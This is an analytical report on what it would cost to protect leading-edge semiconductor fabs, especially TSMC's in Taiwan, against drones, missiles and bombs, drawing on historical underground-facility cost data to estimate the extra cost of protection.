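# The economics of protecting advanced chip factories against military attack

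## What a leading-edge fab is and what protecting one would mean

A fab, short for fabrication plant, is a factory that makes computer chips on thin discs of silicon called wafers. Only three companies mass-produce chips with the newest generation of the technology. The largest, Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), does so in Taiwan, which China claims and has not ruled out taking by force. Most of the processors that train and run artificial intelligence are made there. The economics of protecting such fabs concerns what it would cost to build one that could survive an attack, who could pay, and whether the owner could still sell chips at a competitive price.

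No company is publicly known to have built a leading-edge fab underground or armoured one against missiles. The evidence is therefore indirect, and comes from other kinds of underground building, cost estimates, accidents and wartime strikes, and what companies and governments have spent money on instead.

The meaning of "leading-edge" changes over time. In 2026 it covers the processes that chipmakers label 3 nanometres and 2 nanometres. These labels once referred to the size of a feature on the chip, but now they mainly identify the generation of the process.

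### The parts of a fab

Chipmakers start with a bare wafer about the size of a pizza and build circuits on it layer by layer. One machine uses light and a patterned plate, called a mask, to print the outline of a layer. Others etch material away, deposit new material, polish the surface flat or wash it. These machines, called process tools, stand in the cleanroom, a hall with very little vibration. Its air is filtered because a speck of dust is far larger than the features on a chip.

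Intel's *How a Semiconductor Factory Works* describes a building about 21 metres tall, in which the cleanroom is one of four levels. Fans on the level above keep the cleanroom's air free of particles and its temperature and humidity steady. The level below, called the "clean sub-fab", contains thousands of pumps, transformers and power cabinets, and pipes that carry gases and liquids to the tools and take waste away. The bottom level holds the main pipes and ducts, the electrical panels, the compressors and the chillers, which weigh up to 50 tonnes.

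A typical fab has about 1,200 process tools, according to Intel, and newer plants can be larger. Semiconductor Digest reported that Herbert Blaschitz of the fab builder Exyte described a cleanroom of 40,000 square metres with 2,000 tools, each with an average of 50 pipe and cable connections. Protecting such a building means protecting those connections as well as the walls, since a jolt that leaves the concrete standing could still break them.

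A fab also depends on outside supplies. TSMC's application for a local tax break on a possible fab in Texas lists much of the equipment needed to handle them: a central utility plant, ultra-pure water and wastewater treatment, bulk and specialty gas systems, and high-voltage switchgear. Fabs can use as much electricity and water as a city. According to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC’s $22.6 billion Texas plan wouldn’t make 2nm-or-better chips until 2031*, a utility filing put TSMC's Phoenix campus, once complete, at about 1.9 gigawatts of electricity. Another company's two-fab project in Sherman, Texas, would start by using 8 to 10 million gallons of water a day (30 to 38 million litres) and peak at more than twice that.

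### Cost, building time and location

Blaschitz put the cost of a new fab at more than $20 billion, with the building and its systems making up the smaller part. For 2-nanometre production, Tom's Hardware estimates $25 billion to $35 billion for one module that starts about 20,000 wafers a month, and notes that TSMC's $22.6 billion Texas budget falls short of that range. TSMC said in 2025 that it would spend NT$1.5 trillion (US$45.2 billion) on its 2-nanometre site in Kaohsiung (Taipei Times, 2025), which it planned in five parts, or only about $9 billion each. Cheaper construction in Taiwan explains some of the gap, since Blaschitz estimates that building in the West costs twice as much, but tools cost about the same everywhere. The parts may be smaller than a standard module, or the budget may leave out some of the tools. A reasonable working range is roughly $20 billion to $35 billion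 per fab, though the lower end is uncertain.

SemiWiki quoted C.C. Wei, TSMC's chief executive, as telling analysts in April 2026 that a new fab takes two to three years to build and another one to two to reach full output. Blaschitz puts the time from permits and design to the first wafers at 38 months in the United States and 34 in Europe, though he also cited one very large plant in Taiwan that was built in about 20 months. TSMC announced its Phoenix project in 2020 and began volume production there in late 2024, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Marks TSMC's Fifth Arizona Expansion Phase* (2026). An owner who lost a fab could therefore expect to go without its output for three to five years, and longer if the toolmakers had a backlog of orders.

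The three companies are TSMC, Samsung and Intel. TSMC took 72.5 percent of worldwide contract chipmaking revenue in the second quarter of 2026 and Samsung took 5.9 percent, according to figures from the market researcher TrendForce cited by the Korean reporter 서 in *삼성전자, 美 테일러 2공장 내달 착공…1.5배 키워 '2나노 승부'*. Those shares cover both old and new processes. Samsung developed its 2-nanometre process in South Korea and plans volume production in Taylor, Texas, in 2027. Intel makes its own laptop processors on a process called 18A, which is roughly equivalent to 2-nanometre, and is aiming for its next process in 2028. Elon Musk has proposed a fourth entrant, Terafab, with volume production in the second half of 2028, though he has expressed doubts about that date, according to Observer's *Chipmaking Titan C.C. Wei Eyes Texas as TSMC’s A.I. Demand Surges* (2026).

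TSMC's most advanced production is still almost entirely in Taiwan. On TSMC's *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), Wei said the company makes 2-nanometre chips in Hsinchu and Kaohsiung. It makes its 3-nanometre chips in Tainan. The working Arizona fab runs an older 4-nanometre process; 3-nanometre production should start in Arizona in 2027 and in Japan in 2028. Wendell Huang, the finance chief, said in an interview carried in The Korea Times' *TSMC expects 'strong, multi-year' demand for AI chips* (2026) that the newest technology "has to be in Taiwan" until it is stable, because engineers bringing up a new process need to work closely with the research staff. Of nearly 20 TSMC plants now in progress, 13 are in Taiwan.

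### Four levels of threat

Small drones are the cheapest weapon that can reach a fab. They range from quadcopters carrying about a kilogram of explosive to propeller-driven craft that fly hundreds of kilometres and crash into a target with a few tens of kilograms. Each drone does limited damage, but an attacker can send hundreds of them.

Cruise and ballistic missiles carry much more, commonly several hundred kilograms. A cruise missile flies low like an aircraft. A ballistic missile climbs in an arc and comes down at several times the speed of sound, so defenders have little time to respond and the force of the impact adds greatly to the blast.

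Penetrating bombs, or bunker-busters, have thick steel cases and delayed fuses, so they bury themselves before they explode. The heaviest need a large aircraft that can get close to the target. Some ballistic missiles also carry penetrating warheads, so a fab within their range faces this threat even if no enemy bomber gets through.

Nuclear weapons are in a class apart for energy, and also because one that lands close enough ends the matter.

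A fab may be an easier target than its size suggests. In *Slowing Moore's Law*, the essayist Gwern Branwen inferred from the delicacy of cleanrooms and tools that a fab could withstand little blast pressure, and that even a weakened shock wave might do disproportionate damage. This was a plausible guess, but accidents and earthquakes provide better evidence. Branwen also judged that guarding a fab against terrorists would be easy and cheap relative to the cost of the plant, while guarding it against cruise missiles would be very hard. He acknowledged that armed drones might make terrorist attacks harder to stop, and drones have since given small forces a way to bypass perimeter defences.

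### The means of protection

The simplest measure is to strengthen the building with thicker concrete walls, a roof that can stop a warhead, blast doors and shielded air intakes. Fabs already contain a great deal of concrete, 600,000 cubic metres in Intel's example. The roof is the difficult part because it spans a wide hall. At one Intel site, the roof trusses weighed about 300 tons each even without armour to support.

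A further step is to bury the fab under fill. In this method, called cut-and-cover, builders dig a pit, put up the structure inside it and cover it over. The geologist Haneberg points out in *Underground Facilities, Geologic and Structural Considerations in the Construction* that soil near the surface is weak, so the structure itself needs heavy reinforcement. Five metres of earth also puts roughly ten tonnes on every square metre of roof. Ordinary fabs already require large excavations. Intel removes more than a million cubic metres of soil and rock for one, about the volume of a pit 25 metres deep with the floor area of Blaschitz's cleanroom.

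Deep siting means excavating halls in solid rock for protection, by boring machine or by drilling and blasting. A fab's shape makes this difficult, because the most stable openings in rock are round and corners concentrate stress. The widest unsupported span Haneberg could cite was a 61-metre ice hockey arena in Norway. At that width, a cleanroom of 40,000 square metres would be about 650 metres long unless designers split it among parallel caverns and rethought how wafers travel between tools. Fractured or waterlogged rock would also need lining and pumping. Branwen doubts that anyone could hide a competitive underground fab, because it would need so much power and water.

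Active defence means shooting down or disabling an incoming weapon with interceptor missiles, guns, jamming, lasers or microwaves. Unlike a roof over the fab, it also covers the substation and the staff car park. It is mostly a job for the state, because few governments let companies own air-defence missiles.

In general terms, the means and the threats match up like this:

| | Reinforced walls and roof | Cut-and-cover burial | Deep siting | Active defence |
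|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small drones | Good, if the openings are shielded | Good | Good | Good against a few, weak against a swarm |
| Cruise and ballistic missiles | Good against near misses, doubtful against direct hits | Good against most ordinary warheads | Good | Partial; some get through |
| Penetrating bombs | Poor | Poor against the heavier ones | Depends on depth and rock | Works if it keeps the bombers away |
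| Nuclear weapons | Poor | Distant bursts only | Rarely survives a direct hit | One miss is enough |

Much of the table follows from experience with military shelters. In the 1991 Gulf War, American aircraft broke open Iraq's hardened aircraft shelters with 2,000-pound bombs. The Cipher Brief's *Drones Are Changing Warfare And America Isn’t Ready* blames this for a long American neglect of shelters in general. The article argues for shallow burial because a tunnel 15 to 30 feet down (about 5 to 9 metres) is safe from most weapons short of a bunker-buster, and a drone cannot fly in through a window. It also warns that air defences designed for tens or hundreds of aircraft and missiles cannot cope with thousands of cheap drones. But the tunnels it discusses are for vehicles and command posts, and a narrow tube withstands a hit far better than a hall the size of several football pitches. Haneberg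 writes that the survival of a deep site depends on its depth, the strength of the rock above and how easily a weapon can penetrate the ground at the surface, and doubts that more than a few such sites, if any, could withstand a direct nuclear strike.

Even a perfect shelter would leave parts of a fab exposed, because air shafts and entrances have to reach the surface and power lines and water mains run across country. An attacker who cannot break the cleanroom can aim at these connections instead. How well a fab is protected therefore depends on how long it could run on supplies stored inside, or at least whether they would let it shut down safely.

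### Destruction, capture and blockade

Hardening is meant to keep an enemy from destroying a fab, but it does little to stop an enemy from seizing one. Troops who control the ground above can wait outside, and an intact fab would be more valuable to them than a wrecked one. They would still need foreign tools, spare parts and willing engineers to run it.

A blockade could stop a fab without damaging the building. Taiwan generates much of its electricity from imported liquefied natural gas, so a fab buried a hundred metres deep in granite would lose power along with one on the surface. In mid-April 2026, with war in the Middle East disrupting shipments, TSMC could tell investors only that the government had secured gas supplies through at least May. The company held safety stocks of specialty gases, including helium and hydrogen, and bought them from several regions.

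### Three tests of economic feasibility

A protected fab is economically feasible, in the sense used from here on, if it passes three tests.

The financing test is whether someone can raise the money. TSMC ended June 2026 with $110 billion in cash and marketable securities, according to TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), and set its 2026 capital budget at $60 billion to $64 billion. A few billion dollars for concrete would not strain it. The same bill would strain Intel, whose contract-manufacturing arm lost about $2.1 billion on revenue of $5.8 billion in the same quarter, and which has since sold $20 billion of new shares to pay for expansion, according to 권's *삼성전자, 美 테일러로 파운드리 승부수…인텔과 맞불* (2026). A government can also pay where a company cannot or will not.

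The competition test is whether a protected fab's chips still sell against those of rivals that spent nothing on protection. TSMC's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of making the chips, was 66.4 percent in the third quarter of 2026. A 10 percent rise in manufacturing cost would lower that margin by a little over three points if TSMC passed none of it on to customers. TSMC already expects its overseas fabs to lower its margin by two to four points, and customers are still queuing for its chips. But the market is booming, with prices for advanced wafers up about 30 percent in two years by 권's account. A fab built in 2027 will still be selling chips in the next slump, and most of TSMC's competitors have lower margins.

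The alternatives test is whether the same money would buy more safety if spent on something else, such as interceptors, stocks of finished chips or a second fab out of range. It is the hardest of the three to apply, because the alternatives are imperfect substitutes. If the Texas fab opens in 2031 as proposed, on a 2-nanometre process, it will be at least a generation behind TSMC's best plants. The result also depends on who applies the test, because a government has to count the losses of every industry that uses the chips as well as the company's own lost profits. The government may therefore find that a shelter the company was right to refuse is still worth buying.

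## What underground facilities already built have cost

Engineers have put power stations, telephone exchanges, warehouses and weapons factories underground. The costs they report run from about a third of the price of a surface building to several times that price. The construction multiplier is the cost of the underground version divided by the cost of the surface one. Most of the people who supplied the figures build, sell or promote underground space.

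### Norway

In April 1998 the National Research Council, which advises the American government, held a workshop on whether underground facilities could protect power, communications and other essential services. The lowest figures for newly dug space came from Arnfinn Jenssen of the Norwegian Defence Construction Service. According to the council's *Panel 3*, he estimated that the capital cost of an underground military facility was on average about 90 percent of that of a surface one, and that the figure for a hydropower plant was 50 to 60 percent. He put the running costs of an underground hydropower plant at 12 to 25 percent of those of a surface plant.

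Jenssen could draw on extensive experience, since Norway then had about 3,000 underground military facilities and more than 200 underground hydropower stations. It is less clear what he compared them with. A surface bunker that can stop a bomb costs far more than an ordinary office block, so 90 percent of the bunker's price might be several times the price of the office. In closing remarks reported by the National Research Council, George Baker called for comparisons with surface buildings that give the same protection. That comparison would help a government choosing between two kinds of shelter, but a chipmaker has to compare its shelter with an ordinary fab, because that is what its competitors will have.

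The American participants expected new underground space to cost considerably more than surface space in the United States, and the National Research Council noted their concern that the figures conflicted so badly. In the Council's *Panel 4*, Carl Peterson, whose institute promoted better drilling technology, accepted that the economics worked out well in Norway, but added that government regulation had still been needed to make people build underground there.

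Building hydropower stations underground can save money, but for reasons that don't apply to fabs. The Norwegian Tunnelling Society's *Sustainable Underground Concepts* (2006) explains that power companies first replaced steel water pipes with rock tunnels around 1920, when steel was scarce and expensive. After 1945, cheaper blasting made underground stations the most economical choice wherever there was enough rock. The tunnels need little lining, typically 2 to 4 percent, because operators accept that some stones will fall into the water and build a trap to catch them. A fab has no steel water pipes to replace, and its cleanroom could not operate with stones falling from the roof.

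Norway's underground telephone exchanges are a closer comparison for a buried fab. From the 1960s the telephone authority put many of them in caverns under towns, in rock that ranged from weak schist to good granite. A typical cavern was 16 metres wide and damp, and stayed at 6 to 8 degrees Celsius. The builders therefore put up a concrete building inside it, drained the gap between the building and the rock, and kept the rooms at 40 to 50 percent humidity. The telephone authority paid for both the cavern and the building, as the owner of a buried fab would.

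The Norwegian Tunnelling Society reports that underground telephone exchanges cost slightly less over their lifetime than surface ones, mainly because they saved expensive town land and needed less maintenance, but land is a small part of a fab's budget. The Society also notes that the telephone equipment normally cost far more than the construction. For simpler caverns that store oil and gas, it gives a 2004 price of $150 to $310 per cubic metre of storage. Mechanical and electrical equipment made up 50 to 70 percent of that, which leaves roughly $45 to $155 per cubic metre for the rock work. Those caverns have bare rock walls and no people working in them, so the figure is close to a minimum price for hollow space in good rock.

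### Kansas City's old mines

The largest commercial use of underground space is in and around Kansas City, where companies have mined limestone since the 1940s by cutting rooms into the rock and leaving pillars to hold up the roof. Donald Woodard of the Underground Developers Association told the 1998 workshop that businesses were leasing over 30 million square feet there (about 2.8 million square metres), 70 times the floor area of Blaschitz's 40,000-square-metre cleanroom. About 50 businesses with nearly 10,000 employees worked underground. Fitting out a space took three to five months, and annual energy bills were about 15 percent of those for a surface building.

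Tenants paid about a third of surface construction costs, according to Time's *Subterropolis*, because the floor and ceiling were already there. This figure excludes the cost of digging, which the mining companies had recovered by selling the limestone. Peterson said that either a generous military budget or a mine's profits had usually paid for underground space, and that new space was much more expensive than building on the surface in the United States.

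Amber Brunson, an early tenant, moved a plant that made precision optical devices into the caves in 1960 because vibration was causing problems in its surface building. Chipmakers also need floors with little vibration, so this is an advantage of building in rock.

The mines are too low for a fab like Intel's. Time gives the thickness of the limestone seam as 22½ feet, just under 7 metres, which is a third of the fab's height. An owner would have to cut another 14 metres down through the floor, which would make the pillars three times as tall and much weaker. The owner would also have to pay for that digging, so the space would no longer be free.

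### American estimates for factories

After the Second World War the American military considered moving war industries underground but chose to spread factories out instead. The Gisborne Herald's *U.S. War Plants Will Not Go Underground* (1948) reported that General Jacob Devers, who commanded the Army's ground forces, called the idea "not economically feasible". Moving American industry underground would have taken 10 to 13 years, and digging holes big enough for steel mills and aircraft plants would have been prohibitively expensive. Only smaller industries could have gone.

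The most useful estimates for a fab appeared eight years later in *Effectiveness of Some Civil Defense Actions in Protecting Urban Populations* (Balloch, 1956), which gave the cost of three kinds of underground installation as a percentage of the cost on the surface. A precision manufacturing plant would cost 119 percent in an existing mine and 144 percent in a new excavation. A chemical plant would cost 134 and 160 percent. A storage depot would cost 78 and 151 percent, so using an existing mine would cut the cost of a simple building by about half.

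A fab is partly a precision factory and partly a chemical plant, so the closest published multiplier is 1.44 to 1.60. But these were paper estimates, made before anyone had built a modern cleanroom, and they assumed a level of protection that is modest by today's standards. Balloch quoted Army engineers who thought 50 feet (about 15 metres) of cover would be reasonable protection against all weapons then known. Norwegian military designers now want at least 20 metres of solid rock, and protection against the heaviest modern penetrating bombs requires more.

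### German factories in the Second World War

Germany moved part of its arms industry underground while under attack. Its leaders considered the idea in 1943 but made no serious effort until the summer of 1944. In between, they tried scattering the factories. Gilbert's *The Air Offensive Against Germany* describes how the government split 27 aircraft plants among 329 sites in March and April 1944. This made the plants harder to bomb, but there were too few supervisors and inspectors for all the sites, and transport between them was inadequate. Within months, managers were asking for underground space to bring production back together.

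The plan that followed was enormous. The aviation history group TIGHAR gives it as three million square metres, due for completion by early 1946. (Shepherd (2010), in *Economics of Nazi Tunnels*, has over 1,864 square miles, which must be a conversion error, since three million square metres is little more than one square mile.)

The best of the underground factories was at Nordhausen, where workers assembled V-2 rockets and later V-1 flying bombs and jet engines. It had about 93,000 square metres (a million square feet) of working space, more than twice the floor of Blaschitz's cleanroom. Gilbert, an economist who had worked on the American survey of the bombing, judged it reasonably satisfactory for manufacturing. It had four level entrances, the temperature and humidity were tolerable, and the rock neither corroded the machines nor gave off much dust. But the space consisted of two long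 tunnels and about fifty cross tunnels. According to Shepherd's *Chapter Two Porta Westfalica*, the planners of another, narrower German project expected 11,000 square metres of floor with an average width of 7.5 metres. Germany showed that a country can create enough floor area for a fab underground, but not that it can do so in one wide hall.

The planned bunker factories would have been closer in shape to a fab. Builders chose a hill of the right size, covered it with a thick shell of reinforced concrete, and then dug out the earth from under it. Each factory would have had about a million square feet of floor space on several levels. Germany planned eleven and started five, but when the war ended the two most advanced were only about half finished, partly for lack of steel.

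It is hard to say what this cost in money. The US Strategic Bombing Survey's *Aircraft Division Industry Report* (1947) put the burden at millions of man-hours, described it as a tremendous strain on the economy, and concluded that the decision had come too late to help. The SS ran much of the digging and, as Shepherd describes, used forced labour under terrible conditions, so a company could not use a price from that programme to estimate what it would have to pay.

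Output is also a poor measure of success. German fighter production trebled by September 1944, mostly because factories went from one shift to several. Total munitions production peaked in July 1944, just as the all-out move underground was starting. By the end of the year the aircraft plants were relatively safe from bombs, but they could not get engines and parts because the railways had broken down. Gilbert found that every underground plant still depended on outside electricity and transport, as a buried fab would.

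Albert Speer, the armaments minister, doubted that concrete could stop bombers and thought the resources for underground factories would be better spent on fighters.

### Data centres

The most recent price is for data centres. In March 2026, after drones hit Amazon data centres in the Gulf, Jones (2026), in *Data centers are caught in the crossfire of the Iran war*, reported an estimate from Larry Hall, whose Kansas company, Survival Condo, sells bunkers. Hall said a new underground data centre built to withstand nuclear attack costs more than $2,000 per square foot in the United States, about twice as much as one on the surface. A shelter the size of a city block might cost $200 million, excluding energy, cooling and servers. It would take more than three years to build, compared with one and a half to three years on the surface.

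Hall is a seller, and Jones names no finished project that would confirm the ratio. The cheapest facility that Hall's company had priced was an existing bunker of 54,000 square feet for $45 million, or about $830 per square foot. That is a little below the roughly $1,000 that his ratio implies for a new surface building, which fits the older evidence that Balloch's storage depot was cheaper in an old mine.

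A data centre is also easier to bury than a fab. It consists of many identical racks, so the owner can spread them across several small halls connected by cable, whereas a fab has to move each wafer between tools hundreds of times. Even so, few data-centre companies have put their facilities underground. The computer scientist Murat Kantarcioglu told Jones that the cheapest way to protect data is to keep a copy in another region.

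### Why the multipliers disagree

These are the main figures, in order of size.

| Facility | Construction multiplier | Estimate from | What affects the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business space in old mines, Kansas City | about 0.33 | Time | Mining had already paid for the digging |
| Hydropower plants, Norway | 0.5 to 0.6 | Jenssen | Good rock; tunnels replace steel pipes |
| Storage depot in an old mine | 0.78 | Balloch | Hole already there |
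| Military facilities, Norway | 0.9 | Jenssen | Surface version may also be hardened |
| Precision factory in an old mine | 1.19 | Balloch | Hole already there |
| Precision factory, new excavation | 1.44 | Balloch | May include machinery |
| Chemical plant, new excavation | 1.60 | Balloch | May include machinery |
| Data centre in a new bunker, United States | about 2 | Hall | Leaves out energy, cooling and servers |

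American discussions also include an old rule of thumb that building underground costs three to five times as much as building on the surface, and a ratio of about 1.25 drawn from Norwegian projects.

The European Commission's *Annex 13 Case Study Tunneling* found that the unit cost of railway tunnels differed by only about 20 percent between typical good ground and typical bad ground, though by much more in extreme conditions. A 20 percent difference is too small to explain the gap between Jenssen's 0.9 and Hall's 2. Extreme conditions could matter for a fab in Taiwan, though, because the island has strong earthquakes and its rock is young and broken, while Norway's rock is ancient and mostly hard.

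Reused space explains the lowest figures, but a fab too tall for mines like Kansas City's would have to pay for its own hole.

A fab's need for width would probably put it at a disadvantage to every facility in the table. Norwegian power stations usually sit in caverns 15 to 20 metres wide and 20 to 30 metres high. That height would suit a fab, but at a width of 20 metres, Blaschitz's cleanroom would need two kilometres of cavern, split into halls with thick walls of rock between them. Wider halls would reduce the total length, but the owner would have to find exceptionally sound rock and pay for more support.

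The cost of an underground site also depends on the threat it is designed to withstand. Eugene Sevin, a consultant to the American defence department, told the 1998 workshop that the department had designed its underground sites to resist a massive nuclear attack. It then often judged them too costly compared with alternatives such as mobile equipment. A fab that only had to survive drones and conventional missiles would need less protection. The National Research Council suggested that above a certain level of threat, digging may be cheaper than armouring a surface building.

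The largest source of confusion is whether a multiplier includes the machinery. Suppose machinery makes up four-fifths of a project's cost above ground. If the building costs three times as much underground, the whole project costs only 1.4 times as much, because the machinery costs the same in either place. If the building costs five times as much, the project costs 1.8 times as much. The old rule of three to five could therefore be consistent with Balloch's 1.44 and 1.60 if Balloch's estimates include the machinery, but the two disagree if they do not.

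Cost estimates also tend to be too low. International studies cited in the Swiss Federal Audit Office's *Motorway tunnel construction* found that transport projects cost 30 percent more than expected on average, and put the overrun risk for underground structures at 35 percent. Because surface projects overrun almost as much, overruns raise the total budget more than they raise the multiplier for building underground.

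A cost multiplier of 1.5 to 3 seems reasonable for the building work of a fab in newly dug caverns in good rock. The lower figure is Balloch's, and the upper one allows for halls wider than those in Hall's bunkers. In bad rock, a multiplier of 5 would not be surprising.

### Fire, air and access

A buried fab would also cost more to run. Woodard described a fire at Americold Inland, a warehouse complex in the Kansas City mines, that burned for more than two months. The complex had no sprinklers and no plan for putting out a fire. Smoke spread from the burning room into the rest of the site, though parts of the complex stayed open. Woodard said the insurance settlement was billions of dollars, which sounds far too high for a warehouse. He also said fire is not a great threat where there are sprinklers.

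Smoke would do more harm in a cleanroom than in a warehouse, and some of a fab's gases, such as hydrogen, are flammable. Firefighters can open the roof of a surface building to let smoke out, but the owner of an underground one has to install fans and shafts to remove it, divide the halls with fire barriers, and keep escape routes clear of smoke. The Norwegian telephone exchanges had fire barriers around their cable ducts and were built almost entirely of materials that do not burn.

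A fab would lose most of the energy savings that underground storage gets in Kansas City. Stored goods give off little heat, so a cave at a steady temperature needs almost no heating or cooling, but a fab's tools give off heat day and night. Balloch estimated that a precision plant in a new excavation would cost 3 percent more to run than one on the surface, and a chemical plant 6 percent more.

Bringing air into an underground facility is expensive because every opening needs a valve that can stop a blast. Norwegian military designers reduce the airflow by cooling with water. Cooling normally accounts for about 90 percent of the air a facility draws in, so water cooling lets them use much smaller fans, ducts and valves. A fab could also remove much of its heat with water, but it would still have to blow out the fumes from its tools and replace that air with fresh air.

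Moving people and equipment in and out is also hard. Lorries and freight trains drive straight into the Kansas City mines, and Nordhausen had level entrances too. The Germans also tried salt mines that could only be reached by shafts, but Gilbert reports that few of the shafts could handle the flow of workers and materials. Because a fab needs 50-tonne chillers, it would almost certainly have to go into a hillside. Military designers prefer long entrance tunnels with sharp bends, which weaken a blast and hide the position of the main halls, but the bends would make it difficult to bring in large machines.

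The American military built the command centre inside Cheyenne Mountain, Colorado, in the 1960s to survive a nuclear war, so its construction budget is a poor guide to commercial prices. Its later history is more useful because chipmakers have to install new machines regularly. Paul Ryall, who had been in charge of public works there, told the 1998 workshop that replacing the warning system's computers took 13 years and that the budget grew from $1.8 billion to $2.1 billion. Most of that money went on electronics, so the total is not much help in estimating the cost of excavation.

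The long delay had several causes. The staff had to keep watching for missiles throughout the work, which would have slowed it down anywhere. But builders also could not easily move the walls, because some were hardened against electromagnetic pulses, and they had to schedule every power cut and delivery around the people working inside. The old fire protection system used a gas restricted by an international agreement on the ozone layer, and replacing the system room by room was expected to take up to 20 years.

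Cheyenne Mountain's new computers were 1980s technology by the time its refit ended. Chipmakers introduce a new process every two or three years, so a fab that took even half as long to refit would fall two generations behind.

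## Calculating the extra cost of a protected fab

The multiplier of 1.5 to 3 for a fab in new caverns applies only to the building work. Process tools, which take up most of a fab's budget, cost the same anywhere, so the extra cost of protection depends on how much of the budget goes to building rather than tools.

### Branwen's estimate

Few people have estimated the cost of hardening a fab. Gwern Branwen did so in *Slowing Moore's Law*, an essay from about 2012 that he has since revised. He asked whether governments could slow the progress of computing by controlling chip factories, and considered hardening as a way for owners to resist. He thought it would cost too much. He estimated that basic protection would add about 25 percent to the price of a fab, or more than $5 billion, and that protection against nuclear weapons and bunker-busters would add more than 500 percent, or more than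 $125 billion. The latter figure is four or five times what the United States spent developing the first atomic bombs, by his conversion into 2012 dollars.

The 25 percent comes from Linger and colleagues, who argued in 2002 that Norwegian power stations and waste treatment plants cost only about a quarter more underground. Branwen's dollar figures contain an error. He says he based them on TSMC's Fab 15 in Taiwan, which he prices at $9.3 billion, but a quarter of that is $2.3 billion and five times it is $46.5 billion. His figures match a different TSMC fab mentioned in the same essay, which the company was then preparing to build for about $26 billion. A quarter of that is $6.5 billion, and five times it is $130 billion.

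More seriously, he added the quarter to the whole price of the fab, although Linger's premium was only for construction. In effect, he assumed that a lithography machine, which prints the circuit patterns, costs a quarter more in a cave.

The 500 percent is harder to trace. Branwen's only evidence for it is the command centre in Cheyenne Mountain, which he thought was smaller than a fab would need. The centre cost $142 million to build, which Behar (2012), in *The Secret World of NORAD*, converts to about $1 billion. Branwen also quotes a 1997 web page that puts the cost of duplicating the site "with all of its missions" at $18 billion. Route Fifty's *Computers, bodies warm up DOD's cold mountain* (1998) attributes the $18 billion to the General Accounting Office, Congress's auditor, but describes it as the cost of repeating the construction.

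The $18 billion can't cover only the facility. The engineers excavated 4.5 acres (about 18,000 square metres), so the cost would be about $1 million per square metre, compared with roughly $21,500 at Hall's price for a data centre that could withstand a nuclear attack. The figure makes more sense if it also covers the missile-warning systems, whose computer refit alone had a budget of about $2 billion.

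Neither price leads to 500 percent. The 690,000 tons of rock removed from the mountain would have filled roughly 235,000 cubic metres. A hall with the floor area of Blaschitz's cleanroom and the height of Intel's building would be about 840,000 cubic metres, 3.6 times as much. Scaled up by volume, Behar's $1 billion becomes $3.6 billion, or 14 percent of the price of a $26 billion fab. The $18 billion becomes $64 billion, or about 250 percent, and perhaps 350 percent after allowing for inflation between 1997 and 2015. Even these figures overstate the extra cost, because they cover an entire buried site and the owner would have paid for an ordinary building anyway.

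### The formula

Suppose an ordinary fab costs C, and building work makes up a share s of that. The owner spends s × C on the building and (1 − s) × C on tools. If protection multiplies the cost of the building by m, the owner spends m × s × C on the building and the same (1 − s) × C on tools. Subtracting the ordinary total from the protected one gives:

extra cost = C × s × (m − 1)

As a share of the fab's original price, the extra cost is s × (m − 1), where s is the building's share of that price and m is the multiplier that protection applies to the building's cost. The formula subtracts 1 because the owner needs a building in either case, so a multiplier of 5 adds 400 percent to the cost of the building, not 500. The tools cost the same with or without protection, so doubling their price would not change the cost of protection in dollars.

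With s at 0.3, Branwen's multiplier of 1.25 adds 0.3 × 0.25, or 7.5 percent. On the $26 billion fab that is just under $2 billion, less than a third of what his method gives. To add 500 percent, the building would have to cost nearly 18 times as much as an ordinary one, when the highest multiplier in the American rule of thumb is 5. (The $18 billion for Cheyenne Mountain does happen to be 18 times Behar's $1 billion, but that ratio compares an underground site with itself at two prices.)

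### The construction share

Published estimates of the building's share of a fab's cost run from about a fifth to just over a third. Quartz (2026) cites an analysis by the newsletter Construction Physics, which put tools at 70 to 80 percent of a modern plant's cost and the building at 20 to 30 percent. The building's share is higher at Samsung's plant in Taylor, Texas, where the company committed at least $17 billion, including $6 billion for construction, or about 35 percent.

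Construction's share of the cost should be lower in Taiwan, where construction costs about half as much and tools cost about the same. If Samsung could have built the same building for $3 billion and bought the same $11 billion of tools, construction would have been 21 percent of the total. The same multiplier would then add much less to the total cost, though Taiwan's broken rock would probably raise the multiplier.

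It is unclear whether construction's share of the budget is rising or falling. The consulting firm BCG expects both construction and equipment costs to grow. The newest lithography machines cost about twice as much as the previous generation, which lowers the construction share. But each new process generation has historically needed 5 to 15 percent more mask layers, and so more tools and a larger building to hold them. American construction prices were also rising by 6 percent a year when BCG made its estimate.

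The share also depends on accounting, because an owner could enter the cost of the tools' pipe and cable connections (about 100,000 of them in Blaschitz's example) under either construction or equipment. A fair working value is 0.3 for a fab in a Western country and 0.2 for one in Taiwan.

### Worked figures

A price of $25 billion is within the range of $20 billion to $35 billion given earlier. Hunt (2022), in *Sustaining U.S. Competitiveness in Semiconductor Manufacturing*, used industry figures to put a fab that starts 35,000 wafers a month at $24 billion for 3-nanometre chips and $32 billion for 2-nanometre ones. For a $25 billion fab, the formula gives these extra costs:

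| Construction multiplier | Construction share 0.2 | Construction share 0.3 | Construction share 0.35 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 5% ($1.3 billion) | 7.5% ($1.9 billion) | 8.8% ($2.2 billion) |
| 1.5 | 10% ($2.5 billion) | 15% ($3.8 billion) | 17.5% ($4.4 billion) |
| 2 | 20% ($5 billion) | 30% ($7.5 billion) | 35% ($8.8 billion) |
| 3 | 40% ($10 billion) | 60% ($15 billion) | 70% ($17.5 billion) |
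| 5 | 80% ($20 billion) | 120% ($30 billion) | 140% ($35 billion) |

The multiplier affects the extra cost more than the share does. Going from the lowest share in the table to the highest raises the extra cost by three-quarters, while going from a multiplier of 1.5 to one of 3 quadruples it. An owner would therefore learn more about the extra cost by surveying the rock at a particular site than by studying fab budgets more closely.

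Branwen's 25 percent figure is reasonable, but for a different reason than the one he gave. A multiplier of about 1.8 would add about that much at a share of 0.3, and 1.8 is within the range for good rock.

BCG put the cost of building a 2-nanometre fab and running it for ten years at $35 billion to $43 billion. An extra $7.5 billion for protection is 17 to 21 percent of that total, compared with 30 percent of the $25 billion purchase price.

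### Shell and services

The table treats the building as one item, but walls and roof make up less than half of a fab building's cost. Quartz, citing Construction Physics, reports that services such as air handling, exhaust and ultra-pure water account for nearly two-thirds of it, compared with less than a fifth for a family house. Intel counts 1,500 pieces of utility equipment in a typical fab, more than the number of process tools.

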